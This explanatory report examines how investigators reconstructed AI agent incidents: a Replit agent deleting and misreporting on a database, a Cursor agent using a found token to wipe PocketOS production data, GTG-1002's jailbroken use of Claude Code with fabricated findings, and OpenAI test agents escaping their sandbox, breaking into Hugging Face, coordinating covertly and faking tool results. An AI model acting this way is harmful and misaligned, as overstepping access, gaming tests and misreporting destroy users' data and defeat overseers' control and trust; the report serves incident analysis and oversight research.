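It is also unclear why the agent made that claim. SaaStr wrote that the agent "lied" and tried to conceal what it had done. Masad said, according to TechTarget, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", in which case it may simply have been wrong about how Replit worked. The successful rollback is consistent with either explanation. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" after empty query results is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain an earlier action can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

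Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. After an incident like this, somebody needs to count the restored rows and also compare a sample with another source to check that the people exist.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

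In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential problem while working in staging, a separate version of the system for testing. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to ask Railway, the hosting company, to delete a storage volume that held the production database. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked.

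In this case, Crane himself concluded, with good reason, that the recent data was lost. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

In the meantime, Crane helped his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and email confirmations. The payment records might not include the rental dates, and a booking that nobody had paid for might appear only in the calendar or the emails. Stripe's records also showed that the old backup was missing the accounts of newer customers, whom Stripe was still billing.

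Railway then corrected the most important part of Crane's account. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and a customer who saw none there would have had no way to know about the offsite copies. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the database and that Crane confirmed this. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, or how it handled bookings that customers had made in the three-month-old version since the deletion.

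Crane and Abdelwahab report the same command, and Abdelwahab confirms that Railway's API accepted it. Railway was well placed to know this and how much access the token had. But its API handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script, so Railway's records probably couldn't show that an agent had sent the request or that the agent had found the token on Crane's side.

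Abdelwahab repeats both points and adds that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else. He presumably took all this from Crane's post, in which case his account doesn't independently confirm Crane's on these points. Much of what Crane knew about the agent's reasons came from the agent.

Cursor's trace or Anthropic's copy of the conversation might show how the agent got the volume's number and whether anything it had read marked the volume as production. A complete trace could also test the agent's later statement that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, because the trace would include any check the agent made through a tool. Neither record appears to be public.

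Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says he created it to manage domain names and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. Both accept that this token could delete the volume. A dated copy of Railway's token page would help show what Crane could have chosen.

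### GTG-1002, disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to run hacking tools against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms.

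According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It said it had obtained working credentials when they didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Claude also wrote the campaign's working notes, which listed stolen credentials and data and helped operators hand work over to one another. Police who seized only those notes might count break-ins that never happened.

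Anthropic had its own record of what Claude received and produced, but it doesn't explain how it identified the false claims. That record alone would be enough to identify some of them. For example, Claude might have written that a password worked just after a tool result showed that the server had refused it. Comparing claims with tool results fails when the tool results are misleading.

Anthropic gives an example in which Claude extracted data from a database. The table compares what a model provider would normally see at each step with the records the victim might have.

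| Claude's action | What the provider would normally see | What the victim could check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a stolen credential | The login command and the reply | The database's connection log, if it keeps one |
| Reads user accounts and password hashes | The query, and any rows that the software sends back to the model | An audit log of reads, which is often off |
| Creates a new account for getting back in later | The command and the reply | The account itself, or the database's transaction log |
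| Downloads the results | The command and perhaps a file size | Network records of data leaving the organisation |

The attackers' software passed these replies to the provider and could have altered them, though the attackers had little reason to mislead their own agent. A more likely problem is a decoy, a fake system that security teams set up to attract intruders. If Claude reported stealing a customer database from a decoy, the provider's log would look much as it would after a real theft, but the victim would know immediately that the database was fake.

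Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. It reports evidence that the attackers passed their access to other teams after the first break-ins. If those teams used other software, Anthropic's logs would not show what they took. A provider's log can therefore omit real thefts as well as include ones that never happened.

Anthropic says that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions", but does not say how. It notified affected organisations, and some may have confirmed a break-in from their own logs, which would be strong evidence.

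The same limit applies to Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which it based on the volume, speed and pattern of activity. If half of the campaign took place outside Claude and people did all of that half, AI's share of the whole campaign would be only 40 to 45 percent. Nothing published suggests that the hidden part was this large, but Anthropic can't rule it out from its logs.

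Anthropic at first publicly misstated how often its model received requests, although a provider's log should be very good evidence of this. Its online summary gave a peak of thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The mistake was probably in the writing and not in the log, but outsiders had no request counts to check the figure against.

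Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses, domain names and file hashes that other organisations can search for in their own systems if they suspect they were targets. The report also contains no sample logs, names no victims and doesn't give its evidence for blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The lack of file hashes is easier to defend than the lack of network addresses. The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, so the tools' hashes would also match files used by legitimate security testers. Addresses with dates would have been more useful, unless the attackers had used shared or hijacked machines. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the criticism directly. It does say in its report that it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some of them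 may have received these details privately.

### What the companies changed

Replit began separating development databases from production databases soon after the SaaStr incident, initially as a beta, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It also gave the agent access to its internal documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr credits Replit with better rollbacks, although Neon had already described combined snapshots of code and data in May. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes separate recovery methods for the two databases. Customers on the Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the past seven days.

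Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway then added the same delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. A deleted volume may therefore still be available to an investigator for two days.

Prisma, which makes database tools, has gone further by blocking the most destructive commands from any agent its software detects until a person consents. The block doesn't apply to agents the software fails to recognise, and Prisma doesn't attribute the change to either incident.

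Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 accounts, improved its detection of cyber misuse and began work on earlier warnings of autonomous attacks. It also started developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations, but it did not commit in its report to giving outsiders more evidence.

These changes mostly make deletions harder to carry out and easier to reverse. SaaStr also asked for audit trails that record every decision, code change and deployment by an agent. After Replit's update, it wrote that the industry still lacked them.

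## How Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI investigated an alert on its own systems, unaware that its agents had broken into another company. Both companies published accounts, so outsiders can compare them, unlike in the GTG-1002 case, where only the model provider published one.

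### The course of the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI let them install software packages through Artifactory but meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found a flaw in Artifactory that let them send requests outside, and they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. They also took over a code-testing program that someone was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They then entered Hugging Face through the servers that process users' datasets.

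The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, except those of the first and last recovered actions, which come from Hugging Face.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its own settings to an agent |
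| July 11, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, 22:59 | A machine under the agents' control joins Hugging Face's private network |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
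| July 20 | The companies find that they are investigating the same agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

### Logs on a third party's machine

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions in around 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact number of actions as 17,613.

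Hugging Face needed more than its own platform logs to reach this total. It started from logs the agents had left on the machine at Modal, some of which it retrieved during what it calls its "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. It matched these to shell commands and submissions to the code-testing program. It then compared them with its own logs from its API, the nodes (machines in a cluster) that process datasets, and the pods (groups of containers) that run on those nodes.

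According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 3,779 actions on July 9 and 1,135 on July 10, together 28 percent of the total. These actions came before the agents got anything out of a Hugging Face server, and Hugging Face's internal logs couldn't contain them. Its public website might have logged a few, because on July 10 an agent checked whether some leaked user credentials worked.

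Even after July 11, much of the traffic would have been hard to interpret from Hugging Face's side. OpenAI explains that the agents sent commands to the compromised servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face rather than directly. A small program on each server checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results to it. A network log would therefore show Hugging Face's servers connecting to Hugging Face's own website, which is presumably routine.

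The five-second interval could help an investigator match the two sets of logs. If the launchpad's log shows that an agent posted a command at 18:00:00, a server running the program should have picked it up by about 18:00:05, provided the clocks agree. The text of the command could also help match the entries.

The launchpad's logs are weak evidence on their own, because the agents had administrator rights on that machine and could have edited or deleted them. Hugging Face's logs provide a check on them from July 11 onwards. If the launchpad's log has a command to create a file and Hugging Face's log shows the file appearing, the agents can't have made up the entry. For July 9 and 10, most of the checking has to come from OpenAI.

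Most of the 17,613 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Hugging Face's account. The total is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the launchpad's logs.

An investigator needs the victim's records to separate attempts from successes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read one secret object, which held 136 keys. That one success may have mattered more than all 84 failures, so an investigator who counted only refusals could overrate the controls.

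### Language models as log readers

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and tried to separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

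Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The filters could not reliably distinguish an investigator from an attacker by the text alone. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

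Much of the work was decoding the agents' programs, many of which they had split into pieces and encrypted. Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the encrypted programs with GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models. Researchers who later decoded similar material found hundreds of encoding formats, and some of the keys were stored separately from the programs they decrypted.

Decoding is the easiest part of this work to check. The right key, with the pieces in the right order, produces a working program, while anything else usually produces gibberish. A language model can invent a plausible program, so an investigator should repeat the decoding with ordinary software.

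Grouping actions into clusters, or deciding that some were decoys, is harder to verify because a wrong answer can look as sensible as a right one. Hugging Face's summary gives no error rate for either. People could estimate the error by grouping a few hundred randomly chosen actions by hand and comparing the results.

Another risk was that GLM-5.2, the model reading the log, had also produced it. Hugging Face couldn't exclude this on July 16, because it still thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 is one. OpenAI's later announcement that its own models were responsible ruled this out.

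### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face's July 16 announcement contained no hostnames, network addresses or file hashes, so OpenAI had nothing specific to search for in its own logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that first contact to July 16, based on OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's later report gives July 17. Time zones could explain the difference, because an evening in California is already the next day in UTC.

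The alert on July 19 concerned unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on OpenAI's own research systems, and it also had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Agents were still breaking through controls on those systems six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym. It also found that agents in an earlier run had stored a file with an outside company, which its report calls Organization 1, and this led to an account the agents had used for storage.

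On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in at its own company. It also said that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

So the companies could join their records on the two credentials, the hostname and the storage account. Credentials of this kind are normally long random strings, so an accidental match is practically impossible. But two intruders can hold the same stolen credential, so a match doesn't prove that there was a single incident, and OpenAI's report says only that the match made one "possible".

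The storage account has a similar weakness as a clue. It belonged to one of Organization 1's users, and the agents had found its login details in a public archive of leaked text, where someone else could have found them too. The two clues are also not independent, because the agents kept Hugging Face credentials in the account and at least some of its contents were public. An unrelated intruder who found the account could have taken the credentials from it and matched both clues.

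The hostname makes coincidence hard to believe. It belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment, so an outsider would have had little reason to know it or to leave it in Hugging Face's systems. An outsider might conceivably have copied it from the storage account, where the agents also kept material about Artifactory. OpenAI could settle the question from its own records, which show its agents finding credentials, using them and posting them for others.

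All of this came from a routine request rather than from comparing logs. OpenAI had asked another company to cancel some credentials and received a useful answer. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI supplied the attacker's identity on July 21. Hugging Face had been able to describe the attacker only as an autonomous agent framework.

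### Comparing the two accounts

The accounts agree that the agents operated from a base at Modal, entered through the dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to clusters and stole source code. Some of this agreement is weak corroboration, because Hugging Face takes its description of how the agents got out of the test environment from OpenAI's earlier post, and the companies had been in contact since July 20.

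Agreement between the two companies is stronger evidence where each had its own records. Hugging Face says the agents were active in its systems for about two and a half days. This fits OpenAI's time for the first leak of server settings, 04:38 on July 11, which is 2 days, 9 hours and 36 minutes before the last action Hugging Face recovered.

OpenAI's timeline also makes it possible to see how much of a single theft was visible to the victim:

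| Time on July 11 | Step | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12 | An agent prepares a file that will make a Hugging Face server reveal its settings | OpenAI's side |
| 04:35 | It uploads the file to Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 04:38 | It asks to preview the file, and the server returns settings that include credentials | Hugging Face |
| 05:04 | An agent posts the credentials on the message board | OpenAI's side |

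Hugging Face's logs could show an upload and a preview request, both ordinary user actions, but not the last step. So when somebody used the credentials later, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether it was the same agent.

This probably explains why Hugging Face refers to "the agent" throughout its summary. It knew that many machines were involved, since in July it had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. But Wijk and colleagues could get their count of about 700 agents only from OpenAI's records. Only OpenAI could tell which model did what. In its report, it attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

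Hugging Face was better able to determine what the agents had reached. It reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The companies also explain the agents' purpose slightly differently. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while OpenAI says more broadly in its report that they were trying to solve the test. Neither explanation quite matches what Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning.

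Hugging Face's and OpenAI's times for the Modal machine conflict. According to Dubach, Hugging Face recovered a command that ran there with administrator rights at 04:01 on July 9. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code there at 08:30 and first got confirmed administrator rights at 11:34, about four and a half and seven and a half hours after that command. A time-zone mistake is unlikely to explain the gaps, because US time zones differ from UTC by whole hours.

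Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate. In OpenAI's own timeline, an agent had posted full instructions for exploiting the Modal program at 03:32, so another agent could easily have used them by 04:01. OpenAI's transcripts also have gaps, and a newly found record can show that something first happened earlier than previously thought.

The other possibility is that the clock on the Modal machine was hours slow. Hugging Face could test this by comparing the timestamps of some uploads that should appear in both the launchpad's log and Hugging Face's own API log.

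### What changed between versions

Both companies revised their accounts, and some of the edits affect who appears to be at fault. When Willison (2026) quoted Hugging Face's timeline on July 28, it described the launchpad as a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". By August 3, when Schneier quoted the same passage, the timeline described the launchpad as a program "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". The earlier wording could suggest that Modal's own security had failed. Modal says its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI's report repeats this.

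Dubach dates this correction to July 30. According to the same edit, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the program at Modal and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a related benchmark. The edit also replaced firmer wording about answer keys with the more cautious statement about five datasets. In a separate correction, Hugging Face distinguished the four and a half days of the whole campaign from the two and a half days inside its systems.

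OpenAI also updated its first post to say that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The August report then described the Organization 1 account and the program at Modal in detail.

Anyone who relies on these accounts should record which version they used. Quotations like Willison's preserve part of an older version. Hugging Face also links its timeline to a source file on GitHub, where the commit history should show each edit.

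### Evidence that outsiders found

People with no access to either company's logs recovered some of the agents' material because it was public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. A threat-intelligence team catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. The uploads ran from 17:01:52 on July 11 to 01:38:36 the next morning, about 8 percent of the campaign's duration.

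These files are better evidence of theft than a command in a log, because they contain what the agents took. One contains a temporary Amazon cloud credential issued at 18:01:45 on July 11. If the cloud account's audit log shows that credential being issued, Hugging Face could use the log entry to link the file to a particular server.

In September, the founders of Parse, a startup, made a larger find. After learning that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June, they searched public URL-scanning services for other traces. They found shortened web links that each held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* explains that the agents could at first only fetch web pages, so they used chains of these links to store programs that an outside service would run. The researchers decoded more than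 80,000 of these payloads.

Hugging Face told them that it already had copies of the payloads, though it hadn't known about this list of links. If that is right, its own investigation had recovered this kind of material well, because a separately compiled list contained no new payloads, but the only basis for this is Hugging Face's own account. Dividing 17,613 by 80,000 doesn't give the share of the campaign it recovered, because an agent could post a program many times without running it, or post it once and run it many times.

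## Checking agent transcripts against the messages the agents left behind

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, but it had no complete list of what the agents did, so it couldn't tell what share of their actions it had recovered. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with OpenAI's transcripts, which had gaps of unknown size. They could estimate the size of the gaps because the agents had also left messages on the shared board. They picked messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one, and counted how often they found it.

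Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Their report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and came out the same day as OpenAI's.

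### The messages and the transcripts

Agents posted to the board by creating folders on the package server and putting the message in the folder's name. They started their messages with "zz", probably because the usual tool for listing the folders showed the end of the alphabet first. OpenAI's copy of that part of the server contained about 20 million files and folders, and about 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz". With an OpenAI researcher's help, Wijk and colleagues checked the rest and found no sign of intentional messages.

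About 87 percent of the 1.2 million entries were file fragments, because an agent shared a file by splitting it into hundreds or thousands of entries. The researchers identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 other messages, and sampled only the other messages. A random sample of 100 from all the entries would have been mostly file fragments, possibly several from the same file.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents used. For the third visit, it added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for the board's location followed by "zz". The two sets overlapped, so there were about 1,300 distinct transcripts in total.

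### Tracing a message to the action that posted it

A message's text is a good way to match it to the transcript of the agent that posted it, because most messages were long and specific. But agents that only read the message may also have its text in their transcripts, so the search has to find the tool call that posted it. An AI model did the searching, with instructions to try other approaches if the first failed.

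The sender's name helps less, because agents chose their own names and nothing stopped one from using another's. Nineteen agents published public keys on the board on July 13 and began signing their messages, but they had signed only 429 by the end of that day, less than 1 percent of the total.

On the second visit, the researchers sampled 100 messages, 15 of which were about the attack on Hugging Face. Their search found the author of only 3 of those 15 in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more closely and found 6.

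A sample of 15 is too small to give a precise figure. Finding 3 of the 15 is consistent with a true share between about 4 and 48 percent, and finding 6 is consistent with one between about 16 and 68 percent. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between about 20 and 30 percent.

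The search can also miss an author whose transcript is in the set:

share traced = coverage × share of available authors that the search finds

If the search finds five out of six available authors, tracing 25 percent of messages means that the transcripts cover 30 percent of them. OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30 percent. The first search found at most half of the available authors.

About 70 percent of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts the researchers hadn't seen, even though OpenAI had chosen the researchers' set of transcripts by looking for signs of the attack. Searching for known signs tends to find the agents that did what investigators already know about.

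The low figure also helped the researchers get more data. They had asked for broader datasets on August 3, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting more would take a lot of time. After its own test confirmed the gap, OpenAI collected the larger set. On the third visit, the researchers found that agents had faked some tool results. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

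### The final count

The researchers then repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages and the full set of transcripts.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had wiped the activity | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
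| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message, but not when the script did so | 1 |
| Found neither | 1 |

These rows add up to 101 messages, but the figures in the text add up to 100. Wijk and colleagues write that they traced 93 messages to an action and 6 more only to an agent, which leaves 1 traced to neither. The rows for messages traced only to an agent add up to 7. One message may be in two rows, since according to a footnote a background script posted one of the three late messages, but this is only a guess. The error is too small to affect the conclusions.

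They conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of it. Both are reasonable best estimates, but a sample of 100 messages leaves some doubt. They traced 99 of the messages to an agent, which is consistent with a true share of about 95 percent, and 93 to an action, which is consistent with a true share between 86 and 97 percent.

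The late messages appeared 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts ended. This suggests that those transcripts were incomplete, although the script that sent the last message may have kept running after its agent stopped. The two messages missing from the transcripts because of a reset came from one agent, which wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it didn't remember sending. The reset had returned the agent to an earlier state, but its messages were still on the server.

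The researchers separately estimated that 3 to 4 percent of activity was lost to resets. They had first calculated a loss of 7.5 percent of the agents' running time after the agents found the board, based on how often resets happened and how long the lost periods were. OpenAI redacted the researchers' reasons for lowering the estimate, so readers can't check that step.

### What the test can miss

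The final result measures how well the transcripts cover messages, not agents. An agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted once. The one untraced message could represent a single agent that posted often or many that posted rarely.

OpenAI also chose most of the final transcripts by searching for the board's location, and the test measured how well those transcripts covered the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records, and tracing messages can't show how many such agents there were. Agents also communicated elsewhere on the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board contained at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication on the package server during this period. The researchers thought this estimate was plausible but didn't check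 it carefully.

All the messages on an earlier board were lost when OpenAI replaced the package server on July 6. The researchers saw only one transcript from before then.

The lost activity may also be unusual. Some agents took risks that could crash their own containers, and the researchers found weak evidence that tampering attempts had caused some resets. If so, the roughly 7 percent of posting actions that the search couldn't find may include a disproportionate share of the behaviour an investigator most wants to see.

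### Rebuilding the times of actions

OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times of individual actions with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them.

The researchers began with moments when an agent had seen the real time. Some agents had run a command that prints the date and time. Others had received a web response with the server's time in its headers, often because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have. The researchers used a web response only if it was clearly not a cached copy. They also rejected times that conflicted with the transcript's start, end or order. For the early part of some transcripts, they used the server's timestamp on the agent's first message.

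Between two known times, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If two known times t₁ and t₂ are n entries apart, the estimated time of the entry k places after the first is:

t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k / n

Suppose an agent read the clock at 10:00:00 and again 20 entries later, at 10:10:00. An action five entries after the first reading gets an estimated time of 10:02:30. If the first of those entries was a command that ran for eight minutes and the others took equal time, the action happened at about 10:08:25, so the estimate is almost six minutes early. But if both readings are right, the action must have happened between 10:00 and 10:10, however unevenly the agent worked.

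This method has a known time on only one side for anything before the first reading or after the last. In those cases, the researchers extended the trend from nearby readings if at least four of them fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time as the missing point. They also adjusted the method for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

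### How accurate the times are

To test the method, the researchers removed one known time, estimated it from the others and measured the error, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90 percent of errors were no more than about a minute, and 99.8 percent were no more than five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was about 20 minutes.

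This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. Suppose an agent checks the clock 100 times in ten minutes and then works for six hours without checking it. Nearly all the test cases come from the ten minutes, where removing one reading leaves others only seconds away, but most of the actions whose times need estimating are probably in the six hours. The test also required a known time on each side of the removed one, so it barely measures accuracy at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. Removing whole clusters instead of single readings would be a harder and more realistic test.

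A smaller check avoided part of this problem. The researchers asked OpenAI for the true times of 10 clock readings and 10 actions between readings. The clock readings were right to within a few seconds, and the estimated times of the other actions were right to within a few minutes. A few minutes is probably a better estimate than 12 seconds of the error for an action between readings.

Checking ten actions can't rule out serious errors elsewhere. If a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of 10 would contain none of them about 6 percent of the time. Wijk and colleagues expect some estimates to be off by hours when they are far from any clock reading or near the start or end of a transcript.

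The estimated times can show in which hour most agents joined the attack, but not which of two agents acted first in the same minute. For messages, the server's timestamps are better. Traced messages could also help check the estimates, by comparing each message's server timestamp with the estimated time of its tool call. This works only if the investigator matched the message by its text, because matching by estimated time would make the comparison circular.

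### Faked tool results

At least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7 percent, contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests that a reader could easily spot.

Seven percent is the share of transcripts with at least one fake tool result. The share of all tool results that were fake is probably far lower, because most transcripts were extremely long. The figure also doesn't show how often agents in general fake tool results, because these agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to see how they had solved the task. The researchers saw no case in which an agent reasoned about altering a transcript to fool people.

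The search was most likely to find obvious fakes. The AI model used for the search missed several known cases, so the true number is probably higher. A good enough fake might be undetectable from the transcript. The researchers reply that if such fakes existed, they would expect to see some of intermediate quality too, and they found none. That is a fair argument for the period they studied, but they had no transcripts from July 14 to 19, when agents were gaining more control over OpenAI's systems.

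The model received the faked result, so the transcript is still good evidence of what the agent saw when it chose its next action, but it is weaker evidence of what happened on the machine. Neither a tamper-evident log nor the model provider's copy would expose the fake, because both would contain the false result.

In the cases the researchers describe, the agent's transcript showed its preparations. An investigator can therefore look for the first sign of them and give less weight to later results. If one of those results matters, it needs support from a record the agent couldn't change. For example, Hugging Face's logs could confirm that a file arrived there.

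Message tracing can also help detect hidden actions. If an agent hid the action that posted a message, the message would still be on the board, but the search would find no matching tool call. In the final sample, the researchers could explain all but about two of the missing tool calls, so agents probably weren't hiding their posts on a large scale. Agents could still have hidden actions that produced no message.

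### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the server. The researchers could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. Those questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

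OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI let them publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100.

OpenAI didn't pay for the study, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The researchers also knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

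Since both records came from OpenAI, tracing messages could reveal an accidental gap but not whether OpenAI had deliberately removed an agent from both. There is no sign that it did, and it counts in OpenAI's favour that its own larger test confirmed the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. A more independent test would use records OpenAI didn't supply, such as a random sample of the uploads in Hugging Face's logs, and look for the matching actions in the transcripts. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

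### Could agents have changed the board?

Agents also could have altered the board in the week before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they forged administrator credentials for the package server on July 13 and had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by July 19. Wijk and colleagues doubted that agents had altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but had no transcripts from that week to check.

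Deleted messages could make the transcripts look more complete than they were, because a deleted message can't appear in the sample. An investigator could help address this by running the test in the opposite direction, sampling posting actions from the transcripts and checking whether each message is still on the server.

The researchers had some of the material for a reverse test, because they used the transcripts to build a separate list of about 110,000 messages. The server had only about 70,000 messages and files. The researchers think most of the difference came from attempts to post that failed, for example because the message was too long, so it doesn't show that agents deleted 40,000 messages. A reverse test would have to use only messages that the server had accepted.

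### The AI models that did the reading

Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so people couldn't have read them all in six days. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read them instead and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for the researchers to check thoroughly.

They caught some serious errors. One instance left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had proposed a malicious code change under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another instance, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis might have overstated how concerning it was.

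The study's results depend more on these models when a search finds nothing. If a model identifies the tool call that posted a message, a person can check it in the transcript, but the only way to check a failed search is to search again. OpenAI's closer search of the first 15 messages doubled the number found. An investigator could measure how often a model misses the right tool call by testing it on messages whose source is already known.

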